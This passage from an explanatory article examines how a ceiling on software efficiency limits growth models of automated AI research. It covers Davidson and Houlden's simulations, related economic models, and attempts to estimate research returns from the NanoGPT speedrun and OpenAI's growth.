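His argument is weakest for methods like the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM was much smaller at the speedrun's scale than at the frontier's. If many of the remaining improvements also help more at larger scale, researchers could miss them in small experiments and would need more chips to find the improvements assumed in the estimates.

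## How does a ceiling enter a model of AI progress?

In Forethought's model of AI systems that improve AI software, the ceiling holds back progress from the first doubling of software onward. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, progress stops accelerating one sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Some other researchers put limits elsewhere in their models, while others set no fixed ceiling and let the feedback from AI to its own improvement weaken for other reasons.

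### The growth equation

Davidson and Houlden start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

- S is the level of software. An improvement counts as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI system on the same chips.
- dS/dt is the rate at which S rises.
- R is research input, which combines researchers' work with the computing power for their experiments.
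- a is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ measures how well research effort adds up when people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the pace. If λ is 0.6, doubling R raises the pace by only 52%, because people duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

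With λ = 1, this is the formula that METR compared with the speedrun's history.

A ceiling is the assumption that no amount of research can take S past a certain point. Ordinary diminishing returns, in which β is above zero, don't impose such a limit. Suppose research input stays constant, β is 0.25, and software starts out growing at a continuous rate of 69% a year, which would double it every year if it lasted. Software then reaches 56 times its starting level after ten years and about 113,000 times after a century. Growth keeps slowing but never stops, so S eventually passes any given level.

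### Returns to research

If research input grows at a steady rate, software eventually does too. The rise in R^λ then exactly offsets the fall in S^(−β), so software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research input. This ratio is the returns to research, r. Under steady growth, cumulative research input doubles as often as current input, so r is also the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative input.

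Davidson and Houlden hold computing power fixed, so they need the returns to researchers' work alone. They write research input as R = L^α × C^(1−α), where L is that work, C is the computing power for experiments, and α is the weight of L. Doubling L now raises the pace by a factor of only 2^(λα). They call this exponent p, and the returns to research become:

r = p/β

Their median assumptions are λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, which give p = 0.3. Their median for r is 1.2, so β is 0.25.

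Once AI systems do all the research, L rises in proportion to S. Better software then has two opposing effects: it supplies more research labour, and it leaves harder problems to solve. Keeping the same pace after a doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much labour, while the doubling itself supplies twice as much. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is above 1. The rule for the time each doubling takes is:

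next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

| r | Labour needed to keep the same pace | Labour available | Next doubling time, with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7× | 2× | 37% longer |
| 1 | 2× | 2× | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 1.78× | 2× | 3.4% shorter |
| 3.6 | 1.21× | 2× | 14% shorter |

The values 0.4 and 3.6 are the ends of the range that Davidson and Houlden use, and the evidence for r is thin.

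If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinite in finite time. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the one before, so the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 29.4 times the first. If the first doubling took 11.4 days, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 11 months.

Nobody takes the prediction of infinite growth literally, and a ceiling on software is only one of the things that would prevent it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can shoot up to infinity only if the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. In the example, the 100th doubling would take about nine hours and the 200th about 17 minutes. If every doubling needed a new training run that lasted at least a day, software could double at most once a day. That would be extraordinarily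 fast, but it would be ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches infinity in a finite time.

### How the ceiling lowers returns

Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling by lowering r after every doubling. If the ceiling is N doublings away and r starts at r₀, they subtract r₀/N each time. r is half its starting value halfway to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, and zero at the ceiling, where further research produces no more progress.

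Progress stops accelerating when r drops to 1, which happens after this share of the distance:

1 − 1/r₀

For r₀ = 1.2 the share is one sixth. Davidson and Houlden's range puts the ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs away, which would allow 1 to 2.7 OOMs of accelerating progress, or a gain of 10-fold to about 460-fold. Software keeps improving after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The share is very sensitive to r₀. Progress would accelerate for 72% of the distance to the ceiling if r₀ were 3.6, but would never accelerate if r₀ were 1 or below, however far away the ceiling was.

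The assumed ceiling also affects r₀. Davidson and Houlden first estimated r at about 1.7, then adjusted it for the software progress that people will make before AI takes over the research. They assumed a limit about 10 OOMs away, so that r falls by 0.17 per OOM, and expected about 3 OOMs of progress by 2030, which brought r down to 1.2. If they had assumed a limit 6 OOMs away at this step, r would have dropped to 0.85, and automating research would not have started an acceleration. With a limit 16 OOMs away, r would have been about 1.4. A nearer ceiling therefore lowers r₀ and makes r fall faster afterwards.

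### Simulating a near and a far ceiling

The doubling-time rule is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The two simulations below use these values:

- Before automation, software doubles every 3 months.
- Automation makes software progress 8 times faster at once, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days. This is Davidson and Houlden's median guess, from a range of 2 to 32. It assumes enough AI systems to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable ones, each thinking at 30 times human speed.
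- r starts at 1.2 and falls by an equal amount with each doubling, and p stays at 0.3.
- The ceiling is 20 doublings away (6 OOMs) or 53 doublings away (16 OOMs).
- Computing power stays constant.

| | Ceiling 6 OOMs away | Ceiling 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration ends after | 1.2 months | 3.0 months |
| Software gain by then | 10× | 460× |
| Fastest pace, compared with the start | 1.08× | 1.20× |
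| Gain after one year | 17 doublings (5.2 OOMs) | 28 doublings (8.5 OOMs) |
| Pace after one year, compared with before automation | 0.6× | 3× |

The acceleration is surprisingly weak. With the near ceiling, doubling times fall only from 11.4 days to 10.5 by the fifth doubling, then start to rise. The tenth doubling takes 13 days, the fifteenth 33 days and the twentieth almost five years. By the end of the first year, software is improving more slowly than when people did the research, although it could still become roughly seven times better before reaching the ceiling.

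If the pace had jumped 8-fold and stayed there, the year would have had 32 doublings, more than in either simulation. Nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump. The feedback adds at most 20% to it, and the falling returns later take away much more.

With the far ceiling, progress also slows long before it reaches the limit. After ten years, software would have gained about 12.5 OOMs and would still be 3.5 short of the ceiling. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, progress near the ceiling is so slow that the exact position of a distant ceiling hardly matters within a few years. In that period, it mainly affects how fast r falls.

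A larger initial jump adds many more doublings when the ceiling is far away. If automation made progress 32 times faster instead of 8 times, the first year would bring two more doublings with the near ceiling, for a total of 19, and ten more with the far ceiling, for a total of 38. Higher returns also make the distance to the ceiling matter more. If r started at 3.6, the pace would rise to about 5 times its initial level with the near ceiling and about 60 times with the far one.

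### Three years or ten years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times, each time drawing the initial jump, r, p and the distance to the ceiling at random from their ranges, and looked for the fastest year in each run. They compared software progress in that year with the recent pace of all AI progress, half of which they attribute to bigger computers. Three years of AI progress in one year therefore means six years of software progress at the recent pace.

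| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of recent progress equals one OOM of effective compute, so a ceiling less than 10 OOMs away rules out ten years of progress, whatever the returns to research. If the ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere from 6 to 16 OOMs away, 60% of runs have enough room for ten years of progress. Only about 20% of runs achieved that much in one year, so roughly two thirds of the runs with enough room must have failed for other reasons, such as low returns or a small initial jump.

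Davidson and Houlden equate three years of AI progress with 24 doublings of software. Every ceiling in the range allows that many, but a near one allows few more. In the first year, the simulation with the far ceiling reaches 28 doublings and the one with the near ceiling reaches 17.

This comparison depends on how OOMs are converted into doublings. Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to the ceiling in training efficiency, the computation needed to reach a given capability. They count one doubling of training efficiency as roughly two doublings of software, because it also lets a developer train a more capable model. On that scale, a ceiling 6 OOMs away is 40 software doublings away instead of 20. The first year would bring about 25 doublings, just enough for three years of progress. With a ceiling 16 OOMs away, it would bring about 38. Changing the conversion can therefore shift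 the result almost as much as moving the ceiling from one end of the range to the other.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which automation arrives gradually over five years. This version starts earlier, when software is less advanced, so they moved the ceiling out to 9–19 OOMs and raised the median r to 1.7. The chance of ten years of progress in one rose from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years in one barely changed, from 56% to 59%. This is consistent with the ceiling mainly limiting the most extreme outcomes, but the comparison cannot isolate the ceiling's effect because they also changed r.

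Training time matters less than one might expect. In another version of the model, AI systems use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, so that training keeps up with research. The pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of five. The chances are nearly the same as before, at 57% and 19%. Progress speeds up more slowly in this version, but it also slows down more slowly, because training runs can lengthen again as the pace drops.

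Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of AI progress in one year would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of room for software to improve, or a new kind of progress that does not depend on effective compute. They consider the second more likely.

### Slowing early or slowing late

The simplest alternative to the steady fall in r is a hard cap, where r stays at 1.2 until software reaches the limit and then drops to zero. With the values used above, software would reach a ceiling 6 OOMs away in 5.5 months and one 16 OOMs away in 9.3 months. Just before it stopped, it would be improving at 2 times its initial pace in the first case and 6.3 times in the second.

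A logistic slowdown is more gradual. The growth rate is multiplied by the fraction of the maximum level that software has yet to gain:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β) × (1 − S/S_max)

The logistic factor behaves almost exactly like the hard cap. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, software that is halfway there in orders of magnitude has improved 1,000-fold and stands at 0.1% of the maximum. At that point, the logistic factor reduces the growth rate by only 0.1%. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, r has by then fallen to 0.6 and progress is slowing quickly.

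| How progress slows | Accelerating gain, ceiling at 6 OOMs | Accelerating gain, ceiling at 16 OOMs | Time to gain 5 OOMs, ceiling at 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| r falls steadily | 1.0 OOM | 2.7 OOMs | 10.4 months |
| Logistic | 4.7 OOMs | 14.7 OOMs | 4.9 months |
| Hard cap | 6 OOMs | 16 OOMs | 4.8 months |

The shape of the slowdown matters more here than the distance to the ceiling. A logistic ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away allows more accelerating progress than a steadily falling r with a ceiling 16 orders of magnitude away.

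Davidson and Houlden say their assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might fall steeply while the ceiling is far off, perhaps because many remaining improvements need enormous experiments that nobody has the chips to run. Or they might stay close to their present value until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. The argument for an early decline is that returns diminish faster in most other fields than they have in software, and software may come to resemble those fields as it matures. That is a reasonable basis for expecting r to fall, but not for assuming it falls by the same amount with every doubling.

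### Limits on software when hardware can still grow

Epoch AI's *GATE* uses nearly the same growth equation, with spending on software research in place of R. It has a matching equation for hardware, and it bounds the efficiency of both as they approach theoretical maxima. The price of effective compute is:

price = 1/(H × S)

H is the computation per year that a dollar of hardware buys, and S is the efficiency of the software. If software reaches its limit, better hardware can still lower the price of computation, and companies can still buy more chips. A software ceiling in *GATE* therefore slows the growth of effective compute without ending it. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware design helps only new purchases. *GATE* also includes separate constraints on chips, such as supply bottlenecks and the limit that heat places on total computation.

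*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a similar sequence in *GATE* and in Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model. The share of research tasks that AI can do, together with computing power, determines research input. A growth equation of the kind above, which economists call semi-endogenous, converts that input into software efficiency. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, so a ceiling on software in such a model limits only one of the two factors.

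*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* also allows for feedback outside software. Progress in one field can make research in another more productive, and higher economic output can pay for more research. The combined feedback may be strong enough for acceleration even if returns in software alone are too low. Davidson and Houlden's simulations deliberately leave out this wider feedback by keeping computing power constant, so they probably understate total progress if companies keep buying chips.

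### Acceleration that ends without a fixed ceiling

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to describe how strong the feedback is at a given moment, and does not set a ceiling on overall software progress. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed.

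Davidson and Houlden's equation fits this description. When AI does the research, dS/dt is proportional to S^(1+p−β), so the elasticity is 1 + p − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does. At their median values the elasticity is only 1.05, which is why the acceleration in the simulations was so weak.

To apply their condition, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

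They estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, measuring capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The middle quantity must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index would have to make research at least 15% or so more productive. As a rough check, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% a point. They think the fourfold figure is an overestimate, so the true value would be even further below the threshold, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

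Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration, because the elasticities can fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of training much more than others. Suppose training needs two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI improves only one of them:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 1, a 1% gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5%. If A₂ improves 100-fold while A₁ stays at 1, A almost doubles, and a further 1% gain in A₂ raises it by only 0.01%. Amdahl's law also applies inside this feedback loop. AI systems could be improving their part of the software faster than ever while overall progress stalled, until they also learned to improve the other part.

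Individual components can also have low ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency and so can never become more than twice as fast, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. Improving such a component can contribute to a growth spurt, but the gains soon run out. The strength of the feedback at any moment therefore depends on which components AI is improving and how much each can still improve. AI may help most where people can easily check results, as when they time how fast code runs, and a high elasticity measured there could be misleading.

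If capability had a limit, software could keep getting more efficient at an accelerating rate while the AI systems it produced stopped getting much better. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that this is not happening, because capability has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of computation over many orders of magnitude.

They also give an extreme example in which computing power sets the limit:

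C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, T is training compute, and A represents software. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises C from 100 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing unless T also grows. Doubling T would quadruple the highest reachable C, but someone who kept T fixed would miss this and conclude that software had reached its ceiling. The Transformer was a milder case, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

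A limit like this may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to work on. AI companies have been buying more and more chips, so they have had good reason to look for methods that help in very large runs. If computing power stopped growing, human or AI researchers could instead look for methods that make better use of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware may still be possible, but only if research changes direction.

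*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise concludes that acceleration can end because research gets harder. It defines a reproduction number for AI progress that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether improvements build on each other. The initial eightfold jump in the simulations similarly shortens every doubling time without changing r. When the model is extended to several companies that share their improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single company is.

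Two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a note published by METR (2026). They list shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the possible reasons for an acceleration to fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

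## Can a growth model be calibrated on a small training task?

The NanoGPT speedrun can't be used to estimate r, the returns to research, for AI research as a whole. If the speedrun were near its ceiling, the measured value of r would be low. Frontier companies also depend far more on computing power for experiments than the speedrun's entrants do. Estimates based on a frontier company are uncertain too, since OpenAI's growth since 2023 is compatible with values of r from about 0.3 to 2.8.

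### From smaller gains to low returns

Thomas Kwa took the speedrun's shrinking gains as some evidence against a software intelligence explosion. If AI research in general behaves like this, problems would get harder faster than automated researchers improve. Kwa concluded that an explosion was likely only if future AI systems did research exponentially faster than people do now.

He added that this came with many caveats. For example, an hour of work by a future AI system might be worth an enormous number of human hours, even if the cost of training to a given level of capability hardly fell. He also agreed that he had defined an explosion loosely, and that very fast progress might need an r of only about 0.75. Eth and Davidson give an example where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves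 about 30-fold in just under a year.

Gains can shrink steadily even when r is above 1. On a graph of speed against cumulative work, with logarithmic scales on both axes, r is the slope. If r stays at 1.2, going from 100 to 200 hours of work makes training 2.3 times as fast, but going from 1,000 to 1,100 hours makes it only 12% faster. Kwa plotted performance, and its logarithm, against the number of lines of code on a linear scale, so shrinking gains on those plots would not by themselves show that r is below 1.

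### How a ceiling lowers the measured value

The right scales would not remove the main statistical problem. Take a task in which r starts at 1.2 and falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. If the ceiling is N doublings away and researchers have covered a share f of that distance, they have needed this many doublings of cumulative work:

(N/1.2) × ln(1/(1 − f))

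They have gained f × N doublings of speed. Someone who assumes that r was constant divides the second number by the first:

fitted r = 1.2 × f / ln(1/(1 − f))

Halfway to the ceiling, this gives 1.2 × 0.5 / 0.693 ≈ 0.87. This is the harmonic mean of r over the first half, which is slightly below the ordinary average of 0.9 because later doublings take more work and so get more weight.

| Share of the distance covered | r at that point | Constant r fitted to the history |
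|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.47 |

A broader field with a more distant ceiling could have an r of 1.2 even if a small training task gives 0.87. An analyst who overlooks this may conclude from the 0.87 that AI research everywhere has low returns and that automating it would not set off an acceleration.

Correcting for this requires knowing the ceiling. The speedrun has become 35 times faster, which is 5.1 doublings. If its r also started at 1.2 and fell in this way, the fitted value would now be 0.41 with a 45-fold ceiling, 0.85 with a 1,000-fold ceiling, and 1.04 with a million-fold ceiling.

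A falling r also bends the line on the graph, so a long and accurate history might reveal the ceiling. In the speedrun, though, the shift from imported to invented ideas would bend the line even if r did not fall.

### Which hours count as research

The speedrun's r also depends on where the count of hours starts. By METR's estimate, cumulative work rose about fivefold (2.3 doublings) between record 19 and record 82, while training became 2.3 times as fast (1.2 doublings). Dividing the 1.2 doublings of speed by the 2.3 doublings of work gives an r of about 0.52.

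That calculation counts only work done since the contest began, although entrants built on years of earlier research. If 10,000 hours of that research were relevant, cumulative work rose by only 13% over the same records, and r is about 7. In the standard growth equation, r is λ/β, so METR's finding that β was close to zero would make r even higher, with no upper limit. Nobody knows how many earlier hours to include, and that choice affects the estimate more than any measurement error in the contest times.

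The units matter as well. If one doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, 0.52 becomes 1.04, just above the threshold for acceleration.

### An estimate from OpenAI's growth

A contributor to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model replied to Kwa by applying the same kind of growth model to a frontier company. The contributor estimated that since January 2023 OpenAI's headcount had grown about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power for experiments about 3.7-fold. The contributor's median estimate for algorithmic efficiency was a tenfold gain each year. Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input:

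ln 10 / ln 2.3 = 2.76, if only labour matters

ln 10 / ln 3.7 = 1.76, if only computing power matters

A mixture of the two gives a value in between. Since the whole range is above 1, the contributor's first conclusion was the opposite of Kwa's.

These values assume that labour and computing power both keep growing. In a software intelligence explosion the chips stay fixed, so r must be multiplied by α, the weight of labour in research. The 1.76 value assumes that α is zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing.

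| Weight of labour (α) | r if both inputs grow | r with chips fixed | r with chips fixed, if efficiency grows only threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 |

The contributor called the calculation naive and similarly warned that inferring an explosion from a high r would be "totally wrong" if all useful research labour eventually had to wait for experiments.

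In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make nearly the same calculation and get a much lower result. Their growth rates for OpenAI's staff and computing power are almost identical to the contributor's, but they assume that efficiency improves threefold a year. They base the weight of computing power on OpenAI's 2024 spending, which included about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. Computing is 59% of those two combined. A broader calculation gives 75%, and they use 67%. With these figures, r is about 0.96 if both inputs grow and 0.32 if chips are fixed.

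The assumed growth in efficiency therefore accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates. The contributor's figure comes from comparing models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index with their release dates and training computation. The result ranged from about 8-fold to 30-fold a year, depending on which models the contributor included. Kwa suspected that such a wide range meant some assumption was wrong. The contributor replied that the threefold figure covers only pretraining, and that software progress has probably sped up in the past couple of years.

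The headcount is a weak measure too, because it includes people who work in sales, marketing and products. If research staff grew more slowly than the total, r would be higher. The contributor also compares one company's growth with efficiency gains across the industry, although companies learn from each other and from academic research.

### Estimates from other fields

Eth and Davidson avoid relying on one company or task by collecting estimates from several fields:

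| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of the first five. Epoch AI estimated its r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers as a measure of effort. Training efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, so an r of 1.4 means that cumulative research doubled roughly every 13 months.

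The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems by growth of about 7% a year in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates. They advise particular caution because many of those people never worked on improving algorithms.

They then raise their estimate of r because training efficiency leaves out part of software progress. Post-training and faster ways of running models might together double r, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess for current conditions is 1 to 4. They lower this to 0.5 to 2 if hardware is fixed, because researchers could run fewer experiments and would have no new scales of computation to explore.

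Davidson's own route from the image-recognition figure to a single value shows how much depends on such adjustments:

- He starts at 1.4 and doubles it to 2.8 for more capable models.
- Gains from later training and better use of finished models raise it to 4.
- The lack of growth in computing power for experiments lowers it to 3.
- The fixed scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7.

For the last step, Davidson uses a fixed training task. In Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet comparison, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Epoch AI's nine-month figure also includes progress at larger scales, so Davidson multiplies 3 by 9/16. This assumes that the larger scales explain the whole difference. But if methods for matching AlexNet were also approaching their own ceiling, that ceiling explains part of the difference, and the correction is too large. The same confusion between a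 local ceiling and low returns may therefore already affect the estimate of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of historical data can settle the value of r. A common measure of research input is the number of papers published in a field. For language models, this misses work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired the Transformer's residual connections, which carry information past each layer. Counting only the staff and chips at AI companies misses academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

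The data on results are no better. Researchers usually have only an average growth rate for software efficiency, not yearly values, so they have to assume that progress was steady. Epoch AI adds that earlier studies mostly left out the effects of better data and scale-dependent methods. The Transformer, for example, gives a company an extra gain when it trains a larger model. Standard estimates count that extra gain as research progress, although it would not occur on fixed hardware.

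Ho and Whitfill also question the growth equation. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an explosion might multiply the number of researchers many times within months. The equation sets no firm limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

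Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that change one input at a time. For example, an experiment could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and measure how much they improve an algorithm with each. Other experiments would separate the effects of data and algorithms, as Patel and Han have since done at small scale, or test whether methods found in small runs still work in larger ones. Ho and Whitfill accept that testing methods in larger runs might need as much computation as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

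One reader doubted that this was the right approach and would rather study the research tasks that AI systems would have to take over, and the obstacles to automating them, such as learning from little data or continuing to learn after training. Those studies would help show when AI could do the research, but not how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which is what r measures.

### When experiments become the bottleneck

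Speedrun contributors lacked ideas rather than money for experiments. One of the two contributors METR interviewed did most of his work on a single chip that Google provides free online, and spent about $3,000 on computing across 18 records. At 24 hours a record and $150 an hour, his labour would have been worth about $65,000, making computing about 4% of the combined cost.

A full speedrun takes about 80 seconds on eight H100s. At $3 per chip-hour that costs roughly 53 cents, so $3,000 would pay for more than 5,000 runs. A frontier run using 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would cost about $1 billion at the same price and 40% utilisation. Even a trial with a thousandth of that computation would cost about $1 million.

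Companies don't have to test every idea at full size. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computation. Even so, 5,000 trials at $1 million each would cost $5 billion.

Experiments can become the main cost even in the speedrun if ideas are cheap. When METR ran AI agents on the speedrun, experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its own set-up, which encouraged wasteful testing, so a more careful agent might spend less on experiments. Still, a low computing share in human contributors' costs is poor evidence about research in which AI systems produce many ideas.

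If an input's share of spending reflects its weight, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the human contributor's costs imply an α of about 0.96 and OpenAI's costs imply 0.25 to 0.41. Using the speedrun's value for a frontier company would therefore overstate the importance of research labour there by a factor of two to four.

Constant weights may not describe the limit well either. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates how easily labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two substitute for each other in one version of the model, but each is of little use without the other in a version that accounts for the need to run experiments near frontier scale.

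### What a small task can measure

A small task is better suited to comparing researchers than to estimating r. The contributor who replied to Kwa suggested having many AI researchers separately attempt something like the speedrun and measuring how much their results vary. This would test the value of research taste, the skill of choosing informative experiments. In a survey for the AI Futures Project's model, researchers' answers implied that going from median to top human taste would make algorithmic progress about 3.7 times as fast. If AI systems could develop taste far better than the top human level, they might need fewer experiments and avoid much of the computing bottleneck.

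Small tasks could also test how r changes near a ceiling. Researchers could log every hour of work on a task with a known limit, such as a matrix multiplication with a fixed number of operations. They could then check whether returns fall steadily from the start, as Davidson and Houlden assume, or stay high until the program is close to the limit. Davidson and Houlden currently have to guess the shape of the slowdown in their simulations, and repeating this test on several such tasks would give them some evidence for it.

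The speedrun's r, whether low or high, would not set a bound on r for frontier research. It can be too low because the speedrun is near its ceiling, or too high because entrants can borrow ideas and run experiments that need little compute. An analyst would have to measure the size of each effect before using the speedrun's r in a model of frontier AI, and most of the information would then come from those corrections.
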